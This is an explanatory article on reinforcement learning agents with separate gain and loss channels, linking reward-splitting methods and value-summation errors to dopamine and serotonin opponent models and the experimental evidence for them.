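# Reinforcement learning with separate reward and punishment channels

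## Single and separate reward signals in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The designer of the task usually combines good and bad outcomes into a single number per step, called a scalar reward. A delivery robot might receive +10 for a parcel, -50 for a collision and -1 for every second on the road, and when several of these happen at once it receives their sum. According to the paper *Parallel reward and punishment control in humans and robots*, the norm in robotics is for a single controller to do the learning, with punishments represented as negative rewards.

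Some researchers have built agents with one learner for gains and another for losses, combining the learners' estimates only when the agent chooses an action. This design was inspired in part by evidence that animal brains handle reward and punishment in partly separate systems. Each learner, or channel, has its own reward stream and estimates the future rewards in that stream. Understanding the channels requires the vocabulary of ordinary, single-channel reinforcement learning.

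### States, actions and returns

At each step the agent observes a state (for the robot, its position and battery charge), takes an action, and receives a reward and a new state. The agent's policy gives the probability of taking each available action in each state. Some tasks, such as playing chess, break into episodes that end in a terminal state. Others, such as regulating a chemical plant, have no natural end and are called continuing tasks.

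The agent tries to maximise the return, the sum of all future rewards. In a continuing task that sum can be infinite, so each reward is usually multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes now, 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later. A reward of 1 on every step forever then has a discounted return of 1/(1 - γ) = 10.

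The Q-value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the expected discounted return after taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. An agent with the Q-values of the best policy could act optimally by taking the highest-valued action in every state. It starts without them and has to improve its estimates from experience.

### One update, with numbers

Suppose the robot is in a corridor and estimates that driving forward has a Q-value of 4. It drives forward, collects a reward of 2 and reaches a junction. There, it estimates a Q-value of 10 for turning left and -20 for turning right, which leads to a staircase. The discount factor is 0.9.

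The robot adds what it received to what it now expects, then subtracts what it had expected before. The result is the prediction error. The robot moves its old estimate by a fraction of that error, called the learning rate, which is 0.1 here. The rule does not yet specify which of the two turns determines what the robot now expects.

Q-learning, an algorithm from 1989, uses the best available next action, whatever the agent goes on to do:

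- target: 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11
- prediction error: 11 - 4 = 7
- new estimate: 4 + 0.1 × 7 = 4.7

This is a best-case backup ("backup" because value flows back from the later state to the earlier one). SARSA, whose name spells out the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, uses the next action that the agent really takes. If the robot turns left, the result is the same 4.7. But learning agents take a random action now and then in order to explore, and suppose that this time the robot turns right:

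- target: 2 + 0.9 × (-20) = -16
- prediction error: -16 - 4 = -20
- new estimate: 4 + 0.1 × (-20) = 2

If the robot turns right on one visit in twenty, the SARSA target averages 9.65 over many visits, compared with 11 for Q-learning. SARSA uses on-policy evaluation, meaning that it learns the value of the behaviour the agent follows, including slips.

The reward on this step was +2 in both calculations, but the SARSA error was negative. A negative prediction error means that things turned out worse than expected, which can happen even after a pleasant outcome. A punishment is a kind of outcome, but it is easy to confuse with a negative prediction error, especially in discussions of dopamine.

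In a standard example, an agent has to cross a grid from one corner to another, with a cliff running along the edge between them. Every move gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The agent moves at random a tenth of the time. With Q-learning, it learns the shortest route, right along the cliff, and occasionally falls off. With SARSA, it learns a longer route further from the cliff and collects more reward per episode during learning. So an agent with a single scalar reward can learn to avoid danger if one term of its update is changed. But this caution comes from the agent's own random moves, and if these are gradually reduced to zero, both algorithms end up on the path along the cliff.

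### What counts as a punishment

An engineer can train an agent to balance a pole on a moving cart using only rewards or only punishment. She can give it +1 for every step that the pole stays up, or 0 while the pole stays up and -1 when it falls, with discounting so that a later fall is penalized less. Under either scheme, the best policy is to keep the pole up as long as possible.

In a continuing task, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 - γ) to every Q-value, so the order of the Q-values and the best policy stay the same. With γ = 0.9, for example, adding 5 to every reward raises every Q-value by 50. If the original rewards were 3 and -2, they become 8 and 3, and the task no longer contains punishment. "Punishment" therefore has no meaning in such a task until someone defines the zero point and justifies it.

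*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) states that adding a constant to every reward does not change the optimal policy if, from each state, all possible trajectories have the same length. Continuing tasks and tasks with a fixed number of steps meet this condition, but tasks in which the agent can end an episode early often do not. For example, if an episode ends when the agent reaches a goal, and the added constant makes the reward +1 per step, the optimal policy is to avoid the goal.

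*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic environments for learning algorithms, includes a simple one in which the agent can move back and forth between two states or enter a terminal state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and -1 in the other. Without the environment's time limit, and with a discount factor of 0.9, moving between the two states forever is worth 10 in the first version and -10 in the second, while leaving at once is worth 1 and -1. Subtracting 2 from every reward therefore changes the best choice from staying to leaving.

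*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) describes a simulated inverted pendulum whose controller had only costs to minimise. The pendulum drifted towards the condition that ended the episode, because ending it stopped the costs. The usual remedies are an extra penalty for termination or an "alive bonus" on every step before it, and both involve choosing where zero lies on the reward scale.

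De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026), in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, worked out the exact correction. One can think of a finished episode as an endless run of zero rewards. Whoever subtracts b from every reward has to subtract it from those imaginary zeros as well, and their discounted total can be charged in one go: the step that ends the episode loses b/(1 - γ) where any other step loses b. In the shuttling example with b = 2, the final step loses 20. Shuttling forever is then worth -10 and leaving at once -19. The gap between them is 9, just as it was before the shift. (Without discounting the formula divides by zero, and De Asis and colleagues use an equivalent form that charges b once, at the end.)

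Adding a constant to every reward can make the best policy harder to find, even when it doesn't change which policy is best. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) showed that standard discounted methods perform much worse in continuing tasks with such an offset. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) cites their finding that DQN, a version of Q-learning that stores its estimates in a neural network, did poorly with an offset on two small control tasks. With an average reward of 5 and γ = 0.99, every Q-value includes a common part of about 500, which the learner has to get right before the small differences between actions show up. Naik and colleagues address this by subtracting a running average from the rewards.

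Subtracting the average reward from each reward moves zero to the average. A learner that then sorted its rewards by sign would treat every below-average outcome as a loss, and as the agent improved and the average rose, the same outcome could move from the gain channel to the loss channel. In a continuing task, the position of zero is mostly a matter of convenience for a single-channel learner, but with two channels it can determine which of them learns at all.

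### Two ways to split a reward

The sign split starts from a scalar reward and sorts it by sign. Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

r+ = max(R, 0), r- = min(R, 0)

so that a reward of 7 becomes (7, 0) and a reward of -3 becomes (0, -3). At least one of the two numbers is always zero. The gain channel learns a value Q+ from the r+ stream and the loss channel a value Q- from the r- stream. Q+ is never negative and Q- is never positive, and whether the agent may simply add them to recover an ordinary Q-value depends on how each channel does its backups.

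Under a source split, the agent receives gains and harms as two signals, and both can be nonzero on the same step. Kobayashi (2021), in *Hyperbolically-Discounted Reinforcement Learning on Reward-Punishment Framework*, notes that either the environment or the agent can make the division. (He also flips the sign of punishment, so that both of his values are positive.) Where the division happens matters because adding gains and harms together first loses information. If an outcome brings a gain of 10 and a harm of 10, a source split delivers (10, -10). The net reward is 0, so a sign split gives (0, 0) and neither channel registers the outcome.

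The Iowa Gambling Task, a psychological test of decisions under risk, shows how much this can change. A player draws cards from four decks, and each card shows a win, sometimes a loss, and the sum of the two. In *A Story of Two Streams*, Lin, Cecchi and colleagues (2019) gave their ordinary learners the sum and their two-channel learners the win and the loss separately. In one of the task's two payoff schemes, the averages per card are as follows.

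| Deck | Win on each card | Losses | Net average | Source split | Sign split of the net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 150, 200, 250, 300 or 350, each on 1 card in 10 | -25 | (100, -125) | (50, -75) |
| B | 100 | 1250 on 1 card in 10 | -25 | (100, -125) | (90, -115) |
| C | 50 | 50 on 5 cards in 10 | +25 | (50, -25) | (25, 0) |
| D | 50 | 250 on 1 card in 10 | +25 | (50, -25) | (45, -20) |

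For each deck, the two splits give the same net average. Half of deck C's cards carry a loss that exactly cancels the win, so a sign split records no losses for the deck. Under a source split, decks C and D have the same averages. The result of a sign split depends on which gains and losses fall on the same step. If the game showed the win on one step and the loss on the next, the two kinds of split would agree. Lin and colleagues also trained agents on Pac-Man, where each step gives a reward of −1 and each dot gives 10. A sign split turns a step on which the agent eats a dot into (9, 0), so the loss channel omits the time penalty on those steps.

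A source split has its own drawback, because someone has to supply the second signal. Many existing tasks provide only a scalar reward, which can be split only by sign.

### The question, and what the split is supposed to buy

*Avoiding Confusion between Predictors and Inhibitors in Value Function Approximation* (2013) proposed replacing the usual single value with two models, one that predicts future reward and another that predicts future punishment, which requires more computation. It is hard to determine when an agent with two channels behaves better than, or even differently from, an agent with a well-chosen scalar reward, because a designer who has separate figures for gain and harm can triple the harm before subtracting it from the gain. An outcome with a gain of 10 and a harm of 10 then scores -20, and an ordinary single-channel agent will learn to avoid it.

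Advocates of separate channels claim three benefits. One is risk sensitivity, meaning that the agent considers the spread of outcomes as well as their average. A coin toss between +20 and -10 has the same average as a certain 5. With separate channels, the agent averages gains and losses independently, which gives 10 and -5 for the toss and 5 and 0 for the certain reward. An agent that gives losses double weight therefore values the toss at 0 and prefers the certain 5.

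Another reason to separate the signals is safety, meaning fewer harmful outcomes during and after learning. Wang and Uchibe report safer and more risk-aware behaviour in simulated robot navigation. They contrast their approach with constrained methods, which explicitly limit harm and try to prevent violations. Their agents instead learn from collisions during training.

The remaining claim is that separate channels make an agent easier to interpret. A single Q-value of 0 could belong to an action that does nothing or to one that brings large gains and equally large harms, but an observer who sees Q+ and Q- separately can tell which.

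## Dopamine and serotonin as opposite learning signals

Dopamine and serotonin are neuromodulators, chemicals that small groups of neurons release across large parts of the brain, where they change how other neurons respond and learn. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain send much of their output to the striatum, a deep structure involved in choosing actions. Their brief bursts of firing closely resemble the prediction error of reinforcement learning. The neurons fire a burst when an animal gets an unexpected reward. Once a signal reliably comes before the reward, the burst moves to the signal, and the neurons pause if the reward then fails to arrive.

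Serotonin neurons, which sit in the raphe nuclei of the brainstem, show no such clear pattern, but drug experiments suggested that serotonin works against dopamine. Dopamine encourages feeding and working for reward-related cues. Drugs that boost serotonin suppress both behaviors, and drugs that block it increase them. In 1983 the psychiatrist Bill Deakin proposed that serotonin from the dorsal raphe nucleus drives an animal's responses to threat, while dopamine drives its approach to rewards. *Opponent interactions between serotonin and dopamine* (Daw, Kakade and Dayan, 2002) turned this opposition into a reinforcement learning model.

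### The 2002 model

A prediction error can be positive or negative, but a neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero. Suppose a neuron normally fires at 5 spikes per second and rises to 25 for an error of +20. It can signal an error of -5 by falling silent, but it cannot signal -20. Dopamine neurons have a low baseline rate, and many models treat pauses in their firing as negative errors. Daw and colleagues thought such a signal impractical because the baseline rate is low and nobody had shown that the receiving areas can detect a pause. A second group of neurons that fires more when outcomes are worse than expected avoids the problem.

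Evidence from animal learning also suggests that shock and the absence of expected food act on the same aversive system, separate from the system for rewards. If a rat already knows that a light predicts a shock, it learns little about a tone that comes on together with the light, an effect called blocking. A cue that predicts the absence of expected food can also block learning about shock.

The model starts from a version of reinforcement learning that has no discount factor. Each reward counts only by how much it exceeds the long-run average reward per step, written r̄. V(t) is the value of the situation at time t, which is like a Q-value without a particular action attached. The prediction error is

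δ(t) = r(t) - r̄(t) + V(t+1) - V(t)

and the agent estimates r̄ with a running average that it updates slowly. It is the same kind of subtraction that Naik and colleagues later used to remove an offset from rewards.

Daw and colleagues divided this error between the two chemicals by speed. Fast changes in dopamine carry r(t) + V(t+1) - V(t), the slowly drifting level of serotonin carries r̄, and the full error is dopamine minus serotonin. Serotonin therefore rises when rewards have been high for a while, which seems odd for a chemical associated with punishment. It opposes dopamine only because the learner subtracts it.

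Their example is a hungry person who receives single grains of chocolate cereal at random moments. Suppose each grain is worth 1 and one arrives every ten seconds on average. No signal announces the grains, so V stays flat. At first r̄ is 0 and each grain produces an error of 1. Once r̄ has risen to 0.1, each grain produces an error of 0.9, and each second without a grain produces an error of -0.1. When the experimenter stops the supply, the error stays negative until r̄ has returned to 0. Solomon and Corbit described the same pattern in feelings in 1974. Pleasure peaks, settles to a lower level, and turns into displeasure for a while when the rewards stop. They explained it with a fast process and a slow opposing one. In the 2002 model, the slow process is the learner's estimate of its average reward.

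Punishments enter as a second quantity, a(t), with its own long-run average, ā. Daw and colleagues treated them as negative rewards, so the fast part of the error becomes

δp(t) = r(t) - a(t) + V(t+1) - V(t)

and the full error is δp - r̄ + ā. They assigned ā to the slow level of dopamine, partly for symmetry and partly because experimenters had measured raised dopamine after footshocks. Then they divided the fast part by sign. If [δp]+ is the size of a positive error, [δp]- the size of a negative one, and w a number between 0.5 and 1, the two signals are

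dopamine = w[δp]+ - (1-w)[δp]- + ā

serotonin = w[δp]- - (1-w)[δp]+ + r̄

With w = 0.8, an error of +5 raises dopamine by 4 and lowers serotonin by 1. An error of -5 lowers dopamine by 1 and raises serotonin by 4. For any value of w, the change in dopamine minus the change in serotonin equals the full error. At w = 1, dopamine would respond only to positive errors and serotonin only to negative ones, but dopamine neurons do pause when an expected reward fails to arrive.

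In Daw and colleagues' model, the fast serotonin signal is a punishment prediction error, so it should respond to punishments as dopamine does to rewards. An unexpected shock should raise serotonin, and if a tone reliably comes before the shock, the rise should move to the tone. Daw and colleagues called this part of the model speculative. Serotonin neurons that project to the spinal cord responded only weakly to painful stimuli, with 25 to 50% of them showing a small, short-lived excitation. Microdialysis, which measures chemicals in fluid collected from the brain, had shown no fast serotonin signal, but it is too slow to detect one.

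The 2002 model sorts the prediction error by sign, whereas a sign split sorts the reward. If an animal expects 10 and gets 2, a sign split sends the 2 to the gain channel. The 2002 model sends most of the -8 error to serotonin, even though the outcome was pleasant. It has only one value, V, which learns from the recombined error, so in this form it is a single-channel learner.

Daw and colleagues discuss a learner with two values only in their paper's discussion section. They suggest splitting V into V+ and V-, each trained mainly by its own chemical. (They write V- as a positive number and subtract it. Here it is zero or negative, so the total is V+ + V-.) Suppose a bell has come to predict food and has V+ = 10. When the food stops, a single value can only decline to 0, but the two-value learner can keep V+ at 10 and let V- fall to -10. The total is then 0, so the animal stops responding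 to the bell but keeps the original association. This would explain why extinguished responses sometimes return on their own.

Recordings of dopamine neurons fit the symmetrical version of the model badly in at least one case. If an animal learns that a light predicts a reward but that a tone together with the light means no reward, the tone acquires a negative value. When the experimenter then plays the tone alone, nothing is lost at the time the reward would have been missing, so the model produces a positive error. Dopamine neurons did not fire at that time. Daw and colleagues made the simulation match this result by expressing the error entirely as a drop in serotonin, and they acknowledged that they had no compelling justification for doing so. Experiments also disagreed on whether dopamine neurons pause for punishments as they do for missing rewards. Daw and colleagues concluded that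 the brain probably doesn't just split one error between dopamine and serotonin according to its sign.

### Swapping the slow signals

Dopamine affects how energetically animals act as well as what they learn. People with Parkinson's disease, who lose dopamine neurons, move little, and amphetamine-like drugs make animals hyperactive. Niv and colleagues explained this in 2007 by treating speed as a decision. A rat that presses a lever slowly saves effort but gives up rewards it could have collected in the meantime. This loss, the opportunity cost of time, grows with the average reward rate.

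Suppose a rat that waits τ seconds before pressing a lever spends 8/τ units of effort, and its average reward is 2 units per second. Waiting loses it 2τ units of reward, so the effort and lost reward add up to 8/τ + 2τ, which is lowest at τ = 2. If the average reward drops to 0.5, the best delay rises to 4 seconds. A chemical whose level rises with the average reward should therefore make an animal act faster, as dopamine does.

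This conflicts with the 2002 model, in which slow serotonin signaled average reward and slow dopamine signaled average punishment. In *Serotonin and Dopamine*, Cools, Nakamura and Daw (2011) swapped these roles.

| Signal | 2002 model | 2011 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Fast dopamine | reward prediction error | reward prediction error |
| Fast serotonin | punishment prediction error | punishment prediction error |
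| Slow dopamine | average punishment | average reward |
| Slow serotonin | average reward | average punishment |

In the lever example, suppose the rat still collects 2 per second but its presses also bring punishments worth 1.5 per second. The net average is 0.5, and the best delay is again 4 seconds. A serotonin signal for average punishment would therefore slow the rat down, which connects two older theories of serotonin, one about punishment and one about holding back actions. Cools and colleagues also pointed out that the slow dopamine signal could come from the fast one. If a reward of 1 arrives without warning on every tenth step, the fast errors average 0.1, which is the reward rate. Dopamine released in bursts might accumulate, although they noted that large bursts are rare and the brain clears dopamine quickly.

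The swap loses the earlier explanation of why dopamine rises after footshocks, but it accounts for more behaviour. An animal that expects a low return from its time should also be more patient. Cools and colleagues cite experiments in which rats with depleted serotonin preferred small immediate rewards to large delayed ones. They consider Kenji Doya's rival theory, in which serotonin sets the discount factor, to be in effect a special case of theirs.

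The lever argument covers only outcomes that the animal's own actions produce. Sometimes a punishment comes unless the animal acts, as when it has to jump a barrier to escape a shock, and then acting fast is the right response. Cools and colleagues credit Yann-Lan Boureau and Peter Dayan, among others, with showing that a theory of such cases must also account for how actions change outcomes that would otherwise have happened. Whether a task involves reward or punishment is separate from whether it requires action or inaction, but a theory with a single opposition between dopamine and serotonin tends to merge the two. Lowering serotonin in rats impairs their ability to avoid punishment by staying still, but leaves active avoidance intact or slightly improves it.

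Results in people support the same conclusion. Experimenters can lower serotonin for a few hours with a drink that lacks tryptophan, which the body uses to make serotonin. Crockett and colleagues found in 2009 that volunteers given a normal drink responded more slowly when they risked punishment, and that tryptophan depletion abolished this slowing. Depletion did not change their general tendency to respond or hold back. In another experiment, which involved nothing emotional, depletion had no effect on people's ability to stop an action they had already started.

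### Serotonin as a weight on risk

Balasubramani, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2014), in *An extended reinforcement learning model of basal ganglia*, kept dopamine as the prediction error but gave serotonin a different job. In their model, each action has a Q-value and a second estimate, h, of how much its outcomes vary. The learner updates h in the same way as a value: it squares each prediction error, compares the square with the current h, and moves h a fraction of the way. It then chooses by utility,

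U = Q - α · sign(Q) · √h

where sign(Q) is +1 for a positive Q-value and -1 for a negative one. The number α stands for the level of serotonin. When an action promises gains, variability lowers its utility, and when it promises losses, variability raises it. This reproduces the common human tendency to avoid gambles over gains and accept gambles over losses. The model has one value channel plus a measure of spread, and no separate channel for punishment.

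In a test of the model, simulated bees chose between blue flowers that always held 1 microlitre of nectar and yellow ones that held 3 microlitres a third of the time and otherwise none. Both colours average 1 microlitre, so Q = 1 for each. Utility is Q minus α times the standard deviation of the reward. The yellow flowers have a variance of 2, so with α = 1.5 their utility is 1 - 1.5 × 1.41, or about -1.1, compared with 1 for blue. The simulated bees chose blue, and when the colours swapped roles after 15 trials they switched within five more, as real bees did.

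The bee experiment did not manipulate serotonin, but Long and colleagues lowered it in monkeys by depleting tryptophan. The monkeys chose between a certain amount of juice and a gamble, and they gambled more after depletion. Balasubramani and colleagues matched this with α = 1.985 for normal monkeys and 1.658 for depleted ones, but their equation seems to imply that depleted monkeys should gamble slightly less once the values have settled. They measured juice by how many milliseconds the valve stayed open, and subtracted 193.2 from every amount so that small amounts count as losses. Every gamble averaged 140 or 150 milliseconds, so its Q-value is negative and the risk term adds to its utility. A gamble between 50 and 250 has Q = -43.2 and a spread of 100, which gives a utility of about 155 at the higher α and 123 at the lower one. The certain 150 has a utility of -43.2 at both.

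The fit to a third experiment is more convincing. Volunteers predicted whether a picture would lead to reward or punishment, and the correct answers reversed from time to time. Those with depleted serotonin made fewer errors on punishment trials and about as many as before on reward trials. Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.3 produces the same pattern, but only if the equation includes sign(Q). The model also chooses larger delayed rewards more often as α rises, as though α were a discount factor. A computer search picked the best parameters for each experiment separately, and α ranges from 0.3 to nearly 2, so the data only test whether α moves in the right direction when serotonin falls.

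### Drug studies in people

If dopamine drives action towards reward and serotonin drives inhibition in response to punishment, drugs that raise each chemical should strengthen these tendencies separately. Guitart-Masip, Economides and colleagues (2013) tested this in 90 healthy volunteers in *Differential, but not opponent, effects of l-DOPA and citalopram on action learning*. Thirty took L-DOPA, which the body turns into dopamine; thirty took citalopram, an antidepressant that slows the removal of serotonin; and thirty took a placebo.

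The volunteers learned by trial and error what to do after each of four abstract pictures. To win £1, they had to press a button after one picture and not press it after another. To avoid losing £1, they had to press after a third and not press after the last. The correct choice brought the better outcome 80% of the time, and the wrong choice 20%. Each picture appeared 60 times. The design separates action from reward, which most experiments combine. The table gives the proportion of correct responses.

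| | Press to win | Press to avoid loss | Hold back to win | Hold back to avoid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| L-DOPA | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Citalopram | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.75 |

People on placebo found it easier to press a button than to hold back when they could win a reward, and easier to hold back than to press when they had to avoid a loss. *Differential, but not opponent* calls this a Pavlovian bias, in which the prospect of reward prompts action and the prospect of punishment suppresses it, whether or not this helps. L-DOPA weakened the bias, although it should have strengthened it if dopamine mainly linked reward with action. Citalopram made people more inclined to press whether they stood to win or lose, the opposite of what a serotonin signal for inhibition would suggest. The drugs' effects differed significantly only when people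 had to hold back to win.

Guitart-Masip and colleagues fitted learning models to the choices. In the best model, the tendency to press is the sum of the learned Q-value, a constant bias towards pressing, and a Pavlovian term, which is the picture's value times a weight. The Pavlovian term raises the tendency to press when a picture predicts winning and lowers it when a picture predicts losing. L-DOPA reduced the weight, and citalopram raised the constant bias. Allowing different sensitivities to rewards and punishments also improved the fit, but the model still used a single learner that scaled the two outcomes differently. Each picture could bring only gains or only losses, so a second value estimate would have added little.

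This is evidence against the idea that the two chemicals have opposite effects on action and inhibition, but weaker evidence about the punishment prediction error. A single dose of citalopram can reduce the serotonin that reaches the cortex, because it also activates receptors that serotonin neurons use to inhibit their own activity. L-DOPA may have improved control by the prefrontal cortex, which would hide any effect on the striatum.

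A larger body of evidence gives more support to a division of labour between dopamine and serotonin. *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans* (Mkrtchian, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) combined 68 dopamine studies and 39 serotonin studies, all placebo-controlled and in healthy volunteers. It reports each result as a standardised mean difference, where 0.3 means that the drug moved the group's average by 0.3 standard deviations. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

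| Effect of raising the chemical | Dopamine | Serotonin |
|---|---|---|
| All reward measures | 0.18 (0.09 to 0.28) | 0.02 (-0.33 to 0.36) |
| All punishment measures | -0.06 (-0.26 to 0.13) | 0.22 (-0.04 to 0.49) |
| Learning from or sensitivity to reward | 0.26 (0.11 to 0.40) | no association |
| Learning from or sensitivity to punishment | no association | 0.32 (0.05 to 0.59) |
| Vigour when working for reward | 0.32 (0.11 to 0.54) | no association |
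| Discounting of delayed or effortful reward | -0.08 (-0.14 to -0.01) | -0.35 (-0.67 to -0.02) |

Dopamine is associated with reward and serotonin with punishment, roughly as in the 2002 model. The effects are small, and some depend on how Mkrtchian and colleagues classified the drugs. They reversed the sign of the effects of drugs that lower a chemical so that they could combine them with the effects of drugs that raise it. Some dopamine drugs at low doses act mainly on the neurons' own receptors and have the opposite of their usual effect, so they reversed these too. When they classified every drug by its usual action instead, the association between dopamine and reward learning became negligible. They also found signs of publication bias in the overall result for dopamine and reward. Few studies compared the two chemicals directly.

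### From better punishment learning to a punishment signal

The meta-analysis found that people with more serotonin respond more to punishment or learn more from it. The 2002 model makes a narrower claim, that a fast burst of serotonin signals how much worse an outcome was than expected. A pill or a tryptophan drink changes serotonin for hours, so it cannot reproduce such a burst. It might improve learning about punishment by making each loss feel worse, by making people revise their estimates faster, or by altering the slow background level of serotonin, and none of these requires serotonin neurons to compute an error. The few studies that estimated learning rate and sensitivity separately found that serotonin raised the learning rate for punishments and lowered sensitivity to them.

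Individual studies also disagree about the direction of the effect. Raising serotonin improved punishment learning across the studies in the meta-analysis, but lowering it made people better at predicting punishment in the reversal experiment that Balasubramani and colleagues simulated. Roshan Cools and colleagues, who ran that experiment, suggested that a lower background level makes fast bursts of serotonin stand out more. Lan and Browning (2022), in *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us*, consider this reasonable because similar effects occur with dopamine, but they call the evidence indirect. If this explanation is accepted, an improvement after either a rise or a fall in serotonin can support the claim that serotonin signals a punishment prediction error, so drug studies test that claim poorly.

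Other depletion studies implicate serotonin in learning about rewards. Seymour and colleagues, using money as the reward and electric shocks as the punishment, found that volunteers with depleted serotonin were less sensitive to the size of rewards but equally sensitive to shocks. These volunteers also had a weaker signal for reward prediction errors in part of the striatum. Kanen and colleagues found that depletion impaired learning when there were rewards, with or without punishments, but not when there were only punishments. Michely and colleagues gave healthy people citalopram for a week and found slower learning from rewards and faster learning from punishments, which fits the opponent view better.

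Recording from the neurons is a more direct test. Nakamura and colleagues recorded from the dorsal raphe nucleus of monkeys that moved their eyes for large or small amounts of juice. Some neurons fired more for the large reward and others for the small one. Their activity tracked the size of the expected or received reward, not the prediction error that probable dopamine neurons tracked in the same task. Cools and colleagues pointed out that many raphe neurons do not release serotonin, and that nobody could tell whether the recorded ones did.

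Later methods let researchers target serotonin neurons more precisely. Li and colleagues found that sugar, food, sex and social contact quickly activated presumed serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus, while bitter quinine and footshocks did not. A punishment prediction error signal would show nearly the opposite pattern. Cohen, Amoroso and Uchida reported in 2015 that serotonin neurons respond to cues that predict reward. Lan and Browning concluded that there was no direct evidence that serotonin signals a punishment prediction error, and noted evidence that some dopamine neurons may signal errors in predicting unpleasant outcomes.

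In *Opponent control of reinforcement by striatal dopamine and serotonin* (*Nature*, November 2024), Cardozo Pinto, Pomrenze and colleagues tested directly in mice whether dopamine and serotonin act as opposing signals. They bred mice in which they could record and control dopamine and serotonin neurons in the same animal, and focused on the nucleus accumbens, the lower part of the striatum, where the two systems converge. Rewards raised dopamine there and lowered serotonin. When the researchers used light to blunt only one of these responses, the mice learned somewhat less well that a cue predicted a reward. Blunting both severely disrupted learning. Artificially raising dopamine while lowering serotonin reinforced behaviour more strongly than either change alone.

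These experiments show causally that serotonin in the accumbens inhibits reward learning, and that rewards lower serotonin there. The 2002 equations produce this drop whenever w is below 1. But serotonin could inhibit reward learning by responding only to rewards. The 2002 model also predicts that serotonin will rise after an unexpected shock, that this rise will shift to a warning signal as the animal learns, and that serotonin will fall when the expected shock doesn't come.

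The drop in serotonin also seems to conflict with the reward responses that Li and colleagues recorded in the raphe. Serotonin neurons vary, however, and those that project to the accumbens may behave differently from their neighbours. If so, some could oppose dopamine while others respond to reward alongside it, and a drug that raises serotonin throughout the brain would affect both groups.

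## Why separately learned gain and loss values cannot simply be added

Daw and colleagues sketched a learner with two values, V+ and V-, and added them to get the total value of a situation. Later designs often add Q+ and Q- for each action in the same way. The sum is exact if both channels estimate the outcomes of the same behaviour. It can be far off if each channel estimates the outcomes of whatever behaviour is best for that channel alone, as happens when each channel runs ordinary Q-learning separately.

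### Adding values for one fixed policy

Take any policy and keep it fixed. Suppose an action leads to a gain of 5 now and, one step later, to a gain of 2 and a harm of 4 together. With γ = 0.9, the gains have a discounted total of 5 + 0.9 × 2 = 6.8 and the losses a total of -3.6, which makes 3.2. A learner that receives only net rewards gets 5 and then -2, and 5 + 0.9 × (-2) is also 3.2. The totals agree on every possible run, because each net reward is a gain plus a loss and both streams use the same discount factor. A Q-value is an average over possible runs, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Therefore

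Q(s, a) = Q+(s, a) + Q-(s, a)

for every state and action. This is the argument that van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, wrote out for a policy that picks actions at random, and no step of it depends on which policy the agent follows.

If both channels evaluate the same policy with the same discount factor, the fixed-weight sum w+ Q+ + w- Q- equals the Q-value of the single reward w+ r+ + w- r-, so separating the channels does not change which actions the agent finally prefers. For example, an agent that gives losses double weight makes the same choices as a scalar agent whose designer doubled the losses beforehand.

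### What the max operator does

Q-learning does not evaluate a fixed policy. Its best-case backup uses the highest-valued next action, and with two channels there are two candidates for that action. If each channel picks its own, the agent adds two maxima where a scalar learner would take the maximum of one sum. The two differ by

max [Q+(s', a) + Q-(s', a)] ≤ max Q+(s', a) + max Q-(s', a)

where each max runs over the actions a available in the next state s'. To see why, take the action that makes the left side largest. Its gain value is at most the largest gain value in that state, and its loss value is at most the largest loss value, so its total is at most the right side. (The largest Q- is the one closest to zero, which belongs to the safest action.) The two sides are equal only when a single action is best for both channels.

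The same reasoning applies over the whole future. The best overall policy cannot gain more than a policy that only maximizes gains, or lose less than one that only minimizes losses, so the sum of the two best-case values is never lower than the best overall policy's true value.

Adding the best-case gain value to a worst-case loss value, which is learned by backing up the minimum of Q- instead of the maximum, can underestimate the true value rather than overestimate it. The policy that maximizes gains incurs at most the worst possible losses, so its total value is at least this sum, and the best policy does at least as well. The true value therefore lies between the sum that uses the minimum and the sum that uses the maximum.

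### Two rooms

An agent at a door can either take a sure reward of +1, which ends the episode, or enter the room. There is no discounting.

In the linked room, the agent can take a reward of +10, after which it unavoidably loses 12, or it can leave and get nothing. In the unlinked room, one action gives a reward of +10 and a different one gives a punishment of 12. The table lists the correct channel values for each action inside the rooms.

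| Room | Action | Q+ | Q- | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | Grab | 10 | -12 | -2 |
| Linked | Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlinked | First action | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Unlinked | Second action | 0 | -12 | -12 |

A sensible agent leaves the linked room and takes the first action in the unlinked one, so the true value of entering is 0 for the linked room and 10 for the unlinked room. The agent should therefore take the +1 when the linked room is behind the door and enter when the unlinked room is.

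If both channels use best-case backups, the summed value of entering the linked room is 10 + 0 = 10. The 10 comes from grabbing and the 0 from leaving, but the agent cannot do both. Once inside, it compares -2 for grabbing with 0 for leaving, so it leaves and has lost the +1. The sum for the unlinked room is also 10 + 0 = 10, which is correct because the first action is best for both channels.

With a worst-case backup for losses, both rooms are worth 10 - 12 = -2. The agent rightly refuses the linked room, but it also refuses the unlinked one, where it could have earned 9 by avoiding the second action. MaxPain, an algorithm from 2017, combines backups in this way, and Wang and Uchibe say its worst-case rule passes aversive signals back more sharply than best-case methods do.

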